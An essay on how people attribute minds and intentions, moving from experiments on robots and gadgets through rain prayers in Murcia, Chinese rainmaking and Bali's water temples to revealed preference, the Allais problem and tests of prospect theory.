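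Participants then rated how much each gadget had a mind of its own, intentions, free will, consciousness and emotions, on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very much). They were instructed to take the questions literally. The unpredictable gadgets averaged 2.02 and the predictable ones 1.69. The difference is statistically reliable, but both averages are near the bottom of the scale, so participants attributed little mind even to the unpredictable gadgets.

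The descriptions changed how much control the owner had as well as predictability. A second experiment avoids this problem. Fifty-five visitors to a Chicago museum each asked a robot on a screen ten yes-or-no questions of their own. It answered at random, but it said yes five times to some visitors, eight times to others and twice to the rest. On a scale from 1 to 5, the robot scored 1.87 for having a mind when its answers were evenly split, 1.57 when it mostly said yes and 1.26 when it mostly said no. The difference between the first two scores is not statistically significant on its own.

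Wanting to predict seems to have a similar effect. Another 63 people watched six clips of a robot, each of which stopped before the outcome. One clip, for example, stopped before the robot either struck back at a person who had hit it or drew away. Those who had to guess the outcomes, for a dollar per correct answer, rated the robot 2.20 out of 7 on average for having a mind, compared with 1.65 among those who only watched.

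In the last experiment, 42 people saw videos of a puppy, a robot, Clocky and some moving shapes. The experimenters told them to think of two of these as having human feelings and intentions, and to describe the other two as objectively as they could. Participants felt they could understand and predict the first two better, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. But they never made any predictions, so the experiment measured only their confidence. Someone could measure accuracy with the robot clips by telling half the viewers to treat the robot as an agent and seeing which half won more money.

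These studies are small. Related studies seemed to show that a loss of control strengthens belief in God, but van Elk (2025) notes in *‘God of the Gaps’* that researchers who repeated them often got mixed results or no effect.

### If unpredictable things seem like agents

These experiments are a problem for the instrumental view, because if people attribute minds most readily to things they can't predict, talk of agency looks more like a result of failed prediction than a tool for prediction. The museum visitors saw the most mind in the robot whose answers were hardest to guess, and no belief or desire they attributed to it could have helped them guess its next answer.

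Some people suggest that agency is often just an observer's inability to predict. A good video-game player who knows how a weaker friend will react to every attack may feel that he is playing against a machine. A programmer may recognize a bug in behavior that a user takes for hostility from the computer. On this view, a being that could predict us perfectly would see no agents anywhere.

But nobody can predict the toss of a fair coin, and hardly anyone thinks that coins have intentions. Predictable things can also be agents. Someone who has written a simulation of a robot that hunts for food knows exactly how the robot works and that it will find the food, but may still say that it is looking for food. When a prediction fails, people look for an explanation, and a plan behind the event is only one they may try. Surprise explains why they try it, but its usefulness depends on how well they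 predict afterwards.

Predicting what an agent will achieve is also different from predicting what it will do in detail. We can't say which way Bennett's hungry animal will turn next, but we can expect it to go after the rabbit. The intentional stance is most useful when, as with this animal, the movements are hard to predict but the result is not. It helps less with a coin toss, because we can't predict the result either.

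If a tornado unexpectedly changes direction as you drive away from it, you may feel that it is after you, but that feeling doesn't tell you where it will go next. If it turned every time you turned, you could predict its path from yours, and you would have some evidence that it was pursuing you. You would still have to rule out other explanations, such as your car disturbing the air. You could test this by getting out and sending the car on empty, because a tornado that wanted you would stop following the car.

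### A god known only from the drought

Imagine a village where the rains fail in three years out of ten, at random. The villagers believe that their god is angry in the dry years and content in the others. They can explain every drought they have ever had. But they have no sign of the god's anger except the drought itself, so when someone asks in spring what the summer will be like, they can only work out that

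P(drought) = P(angry) × P(drought | angry) + P(content) × P(drought | content) = 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3.

Anyone could have given the same answer by counting the dry summers. The villagers gave the god moods that fit the weather, just as Dennett gave the lectern a desire that fits its staying put.

Rigoli and Lennon (2024), in *The Gods as Latent Causes*, suggest that people arrive at gods by a kind of statistical reasoning. In their example, Neolithic farmers forecast the harvest from their labour, the rainfall and the parasites. When the harvest turns out better or worse than expected, they can attribute the difference to natural causes they haven't measured, to chance, or to a god. Rigoli and Lennon compare inferring a god to the way the brain infers a lion from sharp teeth, long claws and brown fur. But someone who infers a lion from its claws can also expect to hear a roar and find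 a goat missing, while farmers who infer a god's anger from a drought can't expect anything further unless they have some idea of what else an angry god does.

They could improve their model by saying in advance what makes the god angry, because the model could then be shown to be wrong. Suppose they decide that the god is angered by neglect of the spring festival, and forecast a 50 per cent chance of drought after a neglected festival and 10 per cent after a proper one. Over the next 40 years they hold the festival 20 times and neglect it 20 times. Two droughts follow the festivals and ten follow the neglect. We can score the forecasts in the same way as the paths of the yellow triangle, with lower scores being better. The seasonal average of 30 per cent scores 24.43 and the festival forecast scores 20.36, so the odds are about 59 to 1 in favour of the festival forecast. If there had instead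 been six droughts in each group, the odds would have been about 112 to 1 in favour of the seasonal average.

Winning would not show that the festival affects the rain. Perhaps the villagers tend to skip it when the spring is already dry and their animals are too thin to sacrifice. Skipping it would then help predict drought without causing it. The villagers could test this by drawing lots each spring to decide whether to hold the festival. Drought should still be more common after skipped festivals if the god wants a festival, but not if dry springs explained the pattern.

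A believer could object that an all-knowing god would know about the lots, and might forgive people who skipped the festival because of the draw or punish everyone for the experiment. This is fair, because people also behave differently when they know that someone is testing them. But the believer must then say which the god will do before the lots are drawn, because otherwise both rain and drought would fit the belief.

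Van Elk raises a similar difficulty for Rigoli and Lennon's theory. On their account, believers can explain a failed prophecy by deciding that they misread the date or that a different god intervened. Van Elk asks how many failures it would take to change believers' minds, and when they would not attribute a surprise to a god. One proposal is to check whether societies in less predictable environments expect more divine intervention. A positive result would support a theory about why people believe in gods, but it would not show that the gods help anyone predict the rain. The villagers can still answer van Elk's first question for themselves by agreeing beforehand how long to wait for the god to act and how many failures to excuse.

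Even if belief in a god passed such tests, another explanation might predict better. Willard and Russell-Wilks imagine a people who believe that a spirit sends disease to those who don't keep themselves and their homes clean. They clean more, fall ill less often, and take this as proof of the spirit. Their belief correctly predicts the effect of an intervention, which belief in the angry god of the drought never did. But suppose a family with a spotless house drinks from a clear well that contains cholera. They have done everything the spirit wants, so their neighbours would expect them to stay healthy, while anyone who knew about germs would tell them to boil the water.

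## Prayers for rain and temple calendars for rice

The villagers who skipped their festival in dry springs could have forecast drought from whether they held it, even if the festival had no effect on the weather. Prayer seems to have predicted rain in a similar way in Murcia, a dry city in south-eastern Spain where the Catholic church has prayed for rain since at least the fourteenth century. In the working paper *Praying for Rain* (2023, revised February 2026), Espín-Sánchez, Gil-Guirado and Ryan compared the church's records of these prayers with the town council's records of rain. Between 1600 and 1836, notable rain was 71 per cent more likely on a given day if the church had prayed for it in the previous month.

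### Two centuries of prayers in Murcia

The council could ask for prayers, but the church decided when to start and which prayers to use. It usually began during a drought and continued, with increasingly elaborate ceremonies, until it rained. On 8 January 1782, for example, the council asked for prayers because the drought was harming crops and public health. The church took a collection, and on 28 January it began three days of masses for the souls in purgatory. When no rain came, it held a procession through the streets in early February and seven masses for the Virgin of Fuensanta, a local image of the Virgin Mary. The council recorded notable rain on 13 February, and nine days later the church held a mass to thank the Virgin rather than the souls in purgatory.

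Espín-Sánchez and colleagues took their rainfall data from the council's minutes. The council kept the minutes separately from the church and did not publish them, so it had little reason to invent successes. It recorded only notable rains, which fell on about 0.2 per cent of days, or roughly three times in four years.

Prayers and rain were both most common in autumn, with another peak in March, so the calendar could explain the link. The researchers therefore compared each month only with the same month in other years. When there had been a prayer in the last month, the daily chance of notable rain was still 0.144 percentage points higher, which is 71 per cent of the average chance of 0.203 per cent. Without this correction, the figure would have been 93 per cent.

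They also predicted rain from the rain of the previous weeks, and found that adding the prayers improved the predictions, whether they looked back one week or thirteen. Economists call this "Granger causality", a misleading name, since it means only that one series of events helps to forecast another. Prayers against locusts and disease did not predict rain, and neither did rain prayers more than two months old.

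This second check is weaker than it sounds because the council recorded notable rain less than once a year. Its minutes for the last thirteen weeks usually contain no record of rain, so we can't tell from them whether the last ordinary shower fell a week ago or three months ago. The priests would have known, so their prayers may help to forecast rain simply because they reflect how dry it had been.

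The link could also be partly luck. When the researchers replaced the real rain with rain on random days, about 7 per cent of their simulations produced a link as strong as the real one. Prayers that the council had requested predicted rain reliably, while those the church began on its own did not. That difference might also be due to chance.

### How a prayer can seem to bring rain

Statisticians use "hazard" for the chance that something will happen today if it hasn't happened yet. According to modern weather records, the hazard of rain in Murcia falls for about two months after the last rain and then rises, roughly doubling in a long drought.

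Suppose that the daily chance of rain is 2 per cent for the first 30 dry days and 5 per cent after that, whether or not anyone prays. The priests start praying on day 31 and stop when it rains, so rain is two and a half times as likely on days with prayer as on days without. Someone who assumed that the chance would stay at 2 per cent without prayer would put the probability of rain in the next 30 days without prayer at 1 − 0.98³⁰, or 45 per cent. The actual probability is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79 per cent, with or without prayer.

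If the chance of rain is 3 per cent every day, however long the drought, there is no such illusion. The prayers still "succeed" every time, because the priests don't stop until it rains, but it rains on 3 per cent of days whether or not they pray. If the chance falls as a dry spell goes on, praying in a drought would even seem to keep the rain away.

In a model by Espín-Sánchez and colleagues, people make this comparison by assuming that, without prayer, the chance of rain would have stayed at its average for days without prayer. They support a religious leader if it rains sufficiently more often during prayer. Leaders start praying at arbitrary times, but in each generation a leader with more convincing timing can replace the last one. Nobody has to understand the weather or deceive anyone. A leader who waits longer may see a bigger contrast, but will have fewer chances to pray because many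 dry spells will already have ended. In the example above, only 55 per cent last until day 31.

More sophisticated people could make the same mistake. If they expected the chance of rain to rise at a steady rate during a drought, but it actually rose faster and faster, they would still credit the prayers with the difference.

### Forecasting and interfering

A falling barometer predicts a storm, but pushing the needle down doesn't cause one. Similarly, how often it rains when the priests pray is a different question from how often it would rain if we made them pray. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes the first probability as P(rain | prayer) and the second as P(rain | do(prayer)). The first is based on the days when the priests chose to pray, which were also days of long drought, while the second is the chance of rain if we changed only whether they prayed and left the earlier weather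 as it was.

In the invented example,

P(rain | prayer) = 5% and P(rain | no prayer) = 2%,

but once a dry spell has reached day 31,

P(rain | do(prayer)) = P(rain | do(no prayer)) = 5%.

The length of the drought influences both the prayers and the rain. We could remove its effect by comparing days with and without prayer at the same stage of a drought, but the example has no such days, because the priests always pray after day 30 and never before. Another thousand years of the same records wouldn't help. Somebody would have to persuade the priests not to pray during a long drought. The townspeople have never seen a long drought without prayer, so nothing in their experience contradicts what they believe would happen in one.

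Murcia had something close to an experiment on whether prayers bring rain when the Spanish state took the church's property and abolished the tithe, its main tax, in the 1830s. Over the next ten years the church made about 2.7 fewer prayers for rain a year than in the ten years before, and the council did not record any less rain. But this is a weak test. If the prayers caused the extra rain that they predict, each would add about 0.04 notable rains (30 × 0.144 per cent). With 2.7 fewer prayers a year, the city would then lose about one notable rain in nine years, which is too few to detect in a decade of records. Meteorology gives us better grounds than Murcia's archives for thinking that prayers don't bring rain.

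A belief can therefore be useful for one decision and useless for another. A farmer in Murcia who saw a procession and expected rain had a better forecast than the calendar alone would have given him. But in 1651 the priests asked the council for two golden crowns and suggested that they could not perform their prayers without them. To decide whether the crowns were worth buying, the council needed to know what would happen without the prayers, and it could not learn that from how often rain had followed them.

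### Rain rituals in 1,208 societies

Espín-Sánchez and colleagues had assistants search about 370 anthropological texts to find out whether rain rituals are more common where they would seem to work. They looked for rituals among the peoples listed in the *Ethnographic Atlas*, a database of traditional ways of life, and found them in 39 per cent of the 1,208 groups they could classify. The Herero of Namibia sprinkled an ox with water and let it wander, so that the rain would wander about the country too. In Iran, the women of a village captured a neighbouring village's animals in a mock battle and returned them only when it rained. The Puyallup, who lived mainly on fish from a river near present-day Seattle, seem to have had no rain ritual.

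The researchers then used daily records from the weather station nearest to each group to check whether the chance of rain was rising by the time a dry spell had lasted longer than 99 per cent of local dry spells. Among groups where it was not rising, 30 per cent had a rain ritual. The share was 14 percentage points higher among groups where it was rising, after allowing for differences between continents.

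Once the researchers had taken this into account, rain rituals were no more likely in dry places, or in places with long droughts or unreliable rain. The link between rain rituals and a rising chance of rain held only for dry spells that began in the growing season, when farmers most want rain. A rising chance of rain did not make people more likely to believe in a creator god, so it does not seem to go with religious belief in general. Groups with intensive irrigated farming were 37 percentage points more likely to have a rain ritual than groups that did not farm, perhaps because their canals depended on rain and they could not move their fields.

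The study has dates of prayers only for Murcia, so we don't know whether rain followed the Herero's ceremonies more often than chance would predict. The assistants counted a group as having no ritual if they found no clear evidence of one, and some anthropologists may not have asked. In a check of 60 groups against another database, only 25 had usable information there, but the two sources agreed on 22 of those. The weather records are modern, and the typical African group is 200 kilometres from its weather station. The link also disappears if one measures the chance of rain after shorter dry spells. The theory can explain this, because in many places the chance of rain begins to rise only late in a drought, but people would then have had to form their impressions from rare events.

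The groups' climates were not randomly assigned either, so something else about the places where the chance of rain rises may encourage rituals. The theory also does not explain why 30 per cent of groups without a rising chance of rain had rituals.

### Why Chinese rainmaking lasted

China's written records of rainmaking go back more than two thousand years. Hong, Slingerland and Henrich (2024) argue in *Magic and Empiricism in Early Chinese Rainmaking* that the rainmakers really were trying to produce rain. Hong's doctoral thesis, *The Evolution of Ineffective Technologies in Human Societies* (2022), includes an earlier version of the study, with much evidence that people cared about results. In the drought of 1078, the governor of Fuzhou tried five methods in 20 days. The government of the Song dynasty (960–1279) gave official titles to local gods who had answered prayers, but only after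 inspectors had checked the miracles, sometimes by interviewing witnesses. The first Ming emperor gave one god three days to send rain and threatened to ruin its shrine if it did not. He was predicting the god's behavior from what it knew and what it stood to lose, much as one might predict a lazy official's.

Hong offers two main reasons why people who paid such attention to results did not notice that nothing worked. One is that they had so many methods to choose from. Suppose that there are 100 methods, that people try each of them ten times, and that it rains after 30 per cent of attempts whatever anyone does. The number of methods that we should expect to succeed exactly *k* times is

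100 × C(10, *k*) × 0.3^*k* × 0.7^(10−*k*),

where C(10, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts out of ten. This gives about ten methods with five successes, four with six and one with seven. An honest inspector would recommend the last of these, and over its next ten attempts it would succeed about three times. To avoid the mistake, he would have to ignore the successes that had brought the method to his attention and count only later ones.

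The other reason is that people tended to record successes and forget failures. Hong searched China's official dynastic histories for prayers to start or stop rain or snow and found several hundred. Nearly two-thirds have no recorded outcome, and about nine in ten of the rest were successes. If all the missing outcomes were failures, the success rate would be only about three in ten. Historians also counted late results as successes. In the records of the Qing, the last dynasty, 42 per cent of successes came on the day of the ritual, but some came as much as 30 days later. If the chance of rain is 5 per cent each day, rain will fall within 30 days of any ritual 79 per cent of the time.

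The sixteenth-century statesman Zhang Juzheng described the same problem in geomancy, the art of choosing lucky sites for tombs. If one geomancer predicts good fortune, another bad fortune, and a third good fortune followed by bad, one of them is likely to be right, and people will repeat only that prediction.

Even complete records would not help someone who did not compare them with chance. Hong asked members of the Yi, a people of south-western China, about a diviner who correctly predicts the sex of 50 unborn babies out of 100. More than a quarter rated the diviner's ability as high or very high. Fewer than 15 per cent thought that someone guessing would get half right. People who reason like this could believe in rainmaking even where the chance of rain never changes.

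Failures made people doubt particular methods, but they could always blame an insincere official or try a different god. Hong argues that educated Chinese gave up rainmaking only when they adopted Western science. During a drought in 1934, a Daoist master performed a rain ritual in Shanghai and it rained, but many intellectuals still mocked him. About 90 per cent of that year's articles criticising rainmaking mentioned no failed attempts. It was reasonable to reject rainmaking without citing failures, because someone who knows that rain forms when water vapour cools and condenses can work out what would happen without the ritual, which a list of successes can't show.

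### Rites that may never have been meant to bring rain

The Confucian philosopher Xunzi had made the main objection in the third century BCE. If it rains after a sacrifice, he wrote, "it is the same as not sacrificing and having it rain." He was comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise, a comparison the townspeople of Murcia could not make. He still wanted to keep the ritual. He thought educated people should value it as part of their culture, while common people believed it had supernatural effects.

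Some modern thinkers say that the people who perform such rituals are not trying to change the weather. The French sociologist Émile Durkheim separated the sacred from the everyday, and later scholars argued that we should not judge sacred acts as means to practical ends. The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein thought that rainmakers act out of feeling rather than from a mistaken theory. He had read about an African king whom people asked for rain when the rainy season was coming. Wittgenstein argued that if they believed he could make rain, they would ask him in the dry season.

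On this view, the success rate of a rain ritual is no more relevant than that of a wreath on a grave, because the participants made no forecast that a drought could refute. Some participants describe their rituals this way. In 2023, when villagers in l'Espunyola, in north-eastern Spain, carried a statue of Our Lady of the Torrents in procession during a drought, Bishop Francesc Conesa said that it was "not a magic act" but "an act of trust" (Euronews, 2023).

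Espín-Sánchez and colleagues' theory suggests another answer to Wittgenstein. People who wanted rain would keep the rituals held shortly before the rains, because those seem to work. The symbolic view is also hard to reconcile with the emperor's three-day ultimatum and the governor's five methods, since people have little reason to replace a ceremony for failing at something it was not meant to do. The worldwide data count against it too, because a purely symbolic ritual need not be more common where it would seem effective.

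However, a ritual may serve several purposes. In an earlier study of the Murcia prayers, Espín Sánchez and Gil Guirado concluded that the authorities used them to control the population and keep the city stable. In reply to such arguments, Hong says that a ritual has these effects only if the public believes it works. This is probably true when a government wants to appear to be ending a drought, but it seems too strong as a general rule, since mourners can take comfort from a funeral without expecting it to do anything for the body.

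We can apply the intentional stance to the worshippers themselves to find out what they want. People walking in the same procession might have different aims. Those who perform the ritual only to get rain should lose interest in it if they get a reliable supply of water from somewhere else, while those who value the gathering should keep performing it.

### Temples that set the planting dates in Bali

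Rice farmers in Bali regard their water as a gift from the Goddess of the Lakes. They also belong to a network of temples and use it to decide when to plant, which does affect their harvests.

The terraces get their water from rivers through weirs and small canals. Farmers who share a supply form an association called a subak. In *Cooperation, Games, and Ecological Feedback*, Lansing and Miller (2004) describe a weir on the Petanu river that waters 350 hectares belonging to ten subaks. Each year the subaks' representatives meet at a temple to agree on a planting schedule for the whole area.

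The schedule has to balance water use against pest control. If everyone plants at once, all the fields need the most water at the same time, and there may not be enough. Staggered planting spreads out the demand, but rats, insects and diseases can then always move to a field with rice in it. When neighbouring fields lie fallow together, the pests have nowhere to live. Lansing and Miller report pest losses of around 1 per cent when farmers harvest at the same time, compared with 50 per cent or more when they crop continually.

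A model with two farmers, one upstream of the other, illustrates the choice. A full harvest is worth 1. If both plant on the same date, the upstream farmer takes all the water he needs and the downstream farmer loses a share δ of his crop. If they plant on different dates, each loses a share ρ to pests. If δ is 0.2 and ρ is 0.4, planting together gives harvests of 1 and 0.8, and planting apart gives 0.6 each, so both prefer to plant together. They only need to settle on a date, and the temple can set one without any power to punish them.

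If ρ is only 0.15, the downstream farmer would rather plant on different dates and get 0.85 than plant on the same date and get 0.8, while the upstream farmer still wants to plant on the same date. If neither gives way and each picks a date at random, their harvests total 1.75 on average. Worse pests could raise that total: if ρ increased to 0.25, both would want to plant on the same date and the total would be 1.8, although the downstream farmer would get slightly less than before. Alternatively, the upstream farmer could share some of his water to persuade the other to plant when he does.

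The model fits what farmers told the researchers. *Adaptive self-organization of Bali's ancient rice terraces* (Lansing, Thurner and colleagues, 2017) cites a survey of 150 farmers in which those upstream worried more about pests and those downstream more about water.

### Simulations without a goddess

In the late 1980s the anthropologist Stephen Lansing and the ecologist James Kremer built a computer model of 172 subaks on two Balinese rivers. It included the flow of water and the growth of rice and pests. The US National Science Foundation, which paid for the work, reported in *SBE Nuggets* that they used historical rainfall data and found the temple system far more effective than the government's policy.

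The 2017 model is simpler. It has a grid of 100 by 100 farms, each of which begins with one of four planting schedules at random. A farm's harvest is

*H* = 5 − *a*/(0.1 + *p*) − *bw*,

where *p* is the share of nearby farms with the same schedule, *w* is the share of all farms with that schedule, and *a* and *b* set how much damage pests and water shortages do. In one simulation *a* is 0.5 and *b* is 9.6. At the start, a typical farm shares its schedule with a quarter of its neighbours and a quarter of the region, so its harvest is about 1.2. If all its neighbours adopted its schedule while the region as a whole stayed evenly divided among the four, it would harvest about 2.1. If the entire region planted at once, the water shortage would push the result below zero.

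After each harvest, every farmer copies whichever of the four nearest neighbours did best. Within about ten harvests, or five years at two crops a year, patches of farms with the same schedule form and the average harvest is close to its maximum. Copying the majority of neighbours works about as well, but copying one at random gives worse results. The patches are also similar in size to those in satellite images of six rice-growing regions if the researchers set *b* to about 20 times *a*, where pests and water matter about equally.

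According to the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre where Lansing has worked, he said that a network of water temples almost inevitably emerged in repeated simulations. This result may depend on the model's assumptions. *Coordination in irrigation systems* (2006), which reanalysed Lansing and Kremer's original model, found that whether farmers organised themselves depended on how pests behave and how farmers make decisions.

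### The goddess or the schedule

In the 1970s the government, on advice from consultants to the Asian Development Bank, required farmers to grow new varieties of rice two or three times a year. By 1977 these varieties covered 70 per cent of the terraces in south-central Bali, and farmers had abandoned the temples' schedules. Agricultural offices soon reported chaos in the water supply and surges in pests. New varieties that resisted one pest were vulnerable to the next, and in some areas farmers lost almost the whole crop. By the mid-1980s officials had begun to recognise what the temples did, and the government now supports their role in pest control.

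This is much closer to an experiment than anything in Murcia, because someone changed the planting dates and the harvest changed too. It also helps separate the schedule from the worship, since farmers kept up the temple ceremonies while planting at the wrong times. If the offerings alone had protected the rice, the crops should have survived. The farmers had also changed their rice varieties, so we can't blame the dates for all the damage. But Lansing and Miller's explanation accounts for the pests, and the model includes no goddess, yet its simulated farmers get good harvests by coordinating their planting.

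A believer could reply that the goddess wanted her schedule kept and punished the farmers for dropping it. A forecast based on that belief would have been correct. To tell the two explanations apart, we need a case where they predict different outcomes, such as a temple mistakenly telling neighbouring subaks to plant at staggered times. A goddess who rewards obedience should protect the farmers, but if the losses come from pests, staggered planting would let the pests thrive. Balinese farmers might not expect the goddess to protect them. They choose their schedules by discussion and consensus, with pests and water in mind, and they can regard the water as a gift without thinking that the goddess controls the rats.

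Even if the goddess does nothing, belief in her might affect the harvest by making farmers keep to the agreed planting schedule. In Lansing and Miller's model, belief would matter little where pests are severe, because a farmer who planted on a different date would lose more of his own crop to them. It would matter more where pests are mild and water is short, because a downstream farmer could gain by breaking the schedule, and fear of the goddess might stop him.

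## Leaves, billiard players and shoppers described as choosing

The model of rice farming in Bali predicts when two farmers will plant by assuming that each wants the larger harvest. Economists predict what shoppers and companies will do in much the same way, although few people do the calculations that economic theory describes. In 1953 the American economist Milton Friedman argued that this gap is not a valid objection to the theory.

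Friedman's first example was a tree whose leaves grow as if each deliberately sought as much sunlight as possible, knew the relevant physics and could move at once to any free position. In the northern hemisphere, leaves should then be denser on the south side than on the north, but the difference should shrink or vanish on a northern slope or where something shades the south side. These predictions match experience. Because the explanation is only as-if, it doesn't require leaves to know physics or change places, which they can't do. It also replaces a long list of rules for level fields, hillsides and forests with one sentence.

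Similarly, Friedman says that an expert billiard player shoots as if he knew the formulas for the best paths, judged every angle by eye and did the calculations instantly. Asked how he does it, the player may say that he "just figures it out". Friedman still trusts the formulas to predict his shots, because a player who couldn't get much the same results wouldn't be an expert. Firms, he says, behave as if they knew all their costs and the demand for their goods and chose whatever would bring the highest expected returns. They may actually decide by habit or at random, but firms whose decisions lose money tend to go out of business.

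If Friedman is right, we should judge a theory of choice by its predictions and not by whether people reason as it describes. But he also expects economists to find out where a theory works. The formula for a body falling in a vacuum predicts the fall of a compact ball dropped from a roof very well and that of a feather very badly, and we have to compare predictions with results to learn how much air resistance is too much. How large an error we should accept depends on how well other theories do, and on whether a more accurate one is worth the extra trouble.

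Friedman preferred another explanation, that leaves grow thicker where there is more sun because sunlight helps them grow. It belongs to a more general theory that has survived more tests. The two explanations also lead to different predictions if you put up a wall on the south side of the tree in July. Leaves that could move would be on the other side of the tree by evening, but real leaves stay where they are, and the tree fills out elsewhere only as it grows. Similarly, a billiard player who could solve the equations would adjust his first shot with a heavier ball if you told him its weight, whereas a real expert would probably need some practice.

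The American philosopher Daniel Hausman compared Friedman's advice to buying a used car after a test drive without looking under the bonnet. If you could test the car on every journey you would ever make, you wouldn't need to look at the engine. Since you can't, the engine's condition helps you predict how the car will do on roads you haven't tried.

### Building a chooser from choices alone

Economists can describe choices without examining how the chooser decides. In 1938 the American economist Paul Samuelson proposed a way to do this, now called revealed preference. A shopper reveals a preference for one good over another if she takes it when she could have had the other. She is consistent if she never also takes the second good when she could have had the first.

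Suppose a shopper takes tea when a café offers only tea and coffee, and coffee when it offers only coffee and juice. If the café offers all three, she can't consistently take juice, because she has revealed a preference for coffee over juice. She can't take coffee either, because she prefers tea to coffee, so she must take tea. That choice reveals a preference for tea over juice, so she must also take tea if the café offers only tea and juice. The two observed choices give a ranking (tea, coffee, juice) and predict two new choices.

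These predictions could easily have been wrong. Someone can choose either drink from each of the three pairs and any of the three drinks from the full menu, which makes 2³ × 3 = 24 possible patterns. Only six are consistent, one for each way to rank three drinks, so someone who chose at random would be consistent a quarter of the time.

Utility is a number we assign to each good so that the shopper always takes the available good with the highest number. We could give tea 3, coffee 2 and juice 1, or 100, 7 and −5, since only the order matters. The numbers summarise her choices and do not measure pleasure or anything else inside her.

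The method requires us to decide in advance what counts as the same good. If the shopper takes juice instead of tea one evening, we could say that tea at bedtime is a different good from tea at breakfast, and her choices would be consistent again. Someone who always did this could never be wrong, but would predict no more than Dennett did when he said the lectern wanted to stay put.

Some inconsistent choices are easy to predict. The Indian economist Amartya Sen gave the example of a polite guest who never takes the largest slice of cake. Offered a large, a medium and a small slice, she takes the medium one, but if someone has already taken the large slice, she takes the small one. She has revealed a preference for medium over small and for small over medium. Anyone who knows her manners can predict both choices, and can also predict that she will take a bigger slice if she learns nobody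 else wants any.

### The Allais problem

Many choices are between gambles, where a ranking of the prizes isn't enough. The standard theory, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern put in its modern form in the 1940s, supposes that people multiply the utility of each prize by its probability and add up the results:

*V* = ∑ *pᵢ* *u*(*xᵢ*),

where *xᵢ* is a prize, *pᵢ* its probability and *u*(*xᵢ*) its utility. They then take the gamble with the highest expected utility *V*. The sizes of the utilities now matter as well as their order. For example, someone may prefer a sure million to an even chance of three million because the second and third million would add little to the utility of the first.

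In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais published a problem that this theory handles badly. It consists of two choices, one between A and B and the other between C and D. Imagine that someone will draw one of 100 numbered balls to decide the prize, in dollars:

| Gamble | Ball 1 | Balls 2–11 | Balls 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 million | 1 million | 1 million |
| B | nothing | 5 million | 1 million |
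| C | 1 million | 1 million | nothing |
| D | nothing | 5 million | nothing |

Many people choose A, which makes them millionaires for certain, over B, which has a 1 per cent chance of leaving them with nothing. They also choose D over C, because D's prize is five times as big and its 10 per cent chance of winning is hardly worse than C's 11 per cent.

No utilities fit this pair of answers. Writing *u*(1) for the utility of a million dollars and so on, someone who prefers A to B must have

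*u*(1) > 0.10*u*(5) + 0.89*u*(1) + 0.01*u*(0),

and subtracting 0.89*u*(1) from both sides gives

0.11*u*(1) > 0.10*u*(5) + 0.01*u*(0).

Someone who prefers D to C must have

0.10*u*(5) + 0.90*u*(0) > 0.11*u*(1) + 0.89*u*(0),

and subtracting 0.89*u*(0) from both sides gives

0.10*u*(5) + 0.01*u*(0) > 0.11*u*(1),

which is the exact opposite. The table shows why. Balls 12 to 100 pay the same whether you choose A or B, and the same whether you choose C or D, so they shouldn't affect either choice. For the other eleven balls, A is identical to C and B is identical to D.

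Careless mistakes don't explain the pattern either. The usual way to allow for them is to assume that people choose a gamble more often the more its expected utility exceeds the other's. But A's expected utility exceeds B's by as much as C's exceeds D's, so people should choose C as often as they choose A. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published a version with smaller sums in 1979, in which 82 per cent took the certain prize in the first choice but only 17 per cent took the corresponding gamble in the second.

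### What prospect theory adds

Kahneman and Tversky proposed prospect theory to account for such answers. People still add up values, but they replace each probability *p* with a weight π(*p*), which is too large for small probabilities and too small for large ones. Certainty keeps its full weight of 1. Suppose that one million has a value of 1, five million has a value of 1.4 and nothing has a value of 0, and that the weights are 0.75 for a probability of 0.89, 0.16 for 0.11 and 0.15 for 0.10. Then

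A = 1 and B = 0.15 × 1.4 + 0.75 = 0.96,

C = 0.16 and D = 0.15 × 1.4 = 0.21,

so this person chooses A and D.

But I could have picked other numbers.

With weights of 0.95, 0.20 and 0.12 instead, the same person would choose B and C, which hardly anyone does. If the weights can be set freely, prospect theory allows every pair of answers to Allais's problem, so fitting the common pair is not a success in itself. The weights add predictive power only if the same weights also fit other choices.

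To some extent, people do choose as if small probabilities counted for too much. Kahneman and Tversky found that 72 per cent preferred a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning 5,000 to a sure 5, and 83 per cent preferred losing 5 for certain to a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 5,000. Giving small probabilities too much weight would lead to both preferences, and would explain why people buy both lottery tickets and insurance. However, Kahneman and Tversky published these answers along with prospect theory, so the answers are not an independent test of it.

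Prospect theory also measures gains and losses relative to what a person has now, and gives losses more weight. This explains why many people refuse an even chance of winning $110 or losing $100. Expected utility theory can explain one such refusal if each extra dollar is worth less to the person than the one before. But the economist Matthew Rabin showed in 2000 that, under expected utility theory, someone who refused this bet at every level of wealth would also have to refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning any sum. Hardly anyone is that cautious, so prospect theory explains the refusal better.

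A later change made the theory more reasonable but not clearly more accurate. If a 5 per cent chance has more than half the weight of a 10 per cent chance, replacing a 10 per cent chance of a prize with two 5 per cent chances of slightly smaller prizes can make a gamble look better, so the theory may predict that people will choose a gamble that is plainly worse. Tversky and Kahneman prevented this in 1992 with cumulative prospect theory, which applies the weights to the prizes in order of size.

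### Ten thousand gambles

A fair test needs choices that nobody used to build the theories. In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021) collected people's choices between two gambles in 9,831 problems, more than 30 times as many problems as in the largest earlier dataset. Participants received a bonus based on one of the gambles they had chosen.

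The researchers used neural networks, programs that learn from examples, to find the best curves for utilities and weights that each theory allows, rather than assuming particular curves. They fitted each theory to about 9,000 problems and tested it on about 1,000 others, so fitting the first set closely did not by itself raise a theory's score. The table gives the share of problems for which each theory predicted the gamble that most people chose.

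| Theory | What can vary | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | The value of each sum | 81.41% |
| Prospect theory | Also the weight of each probability | 82.33% |
| Mixture of theories | Values and weights, depending on the problem | 84.15% |
| Unrestricted network | Anything | 84.81% |

Expected utility, which Allais had refuted, still predicted the majority's choice in four problems out of five. Prospect theory predicted only about nine more correctly in every thousand. The best probability weights exaggerated small probabilities much less than psychologists usually find, which Peterson and colleagues attribute partly to their wider range of problems. Cumulative prospect theory did better than original prospect theory with as little data as earlier studies had, but slightly worse with more.

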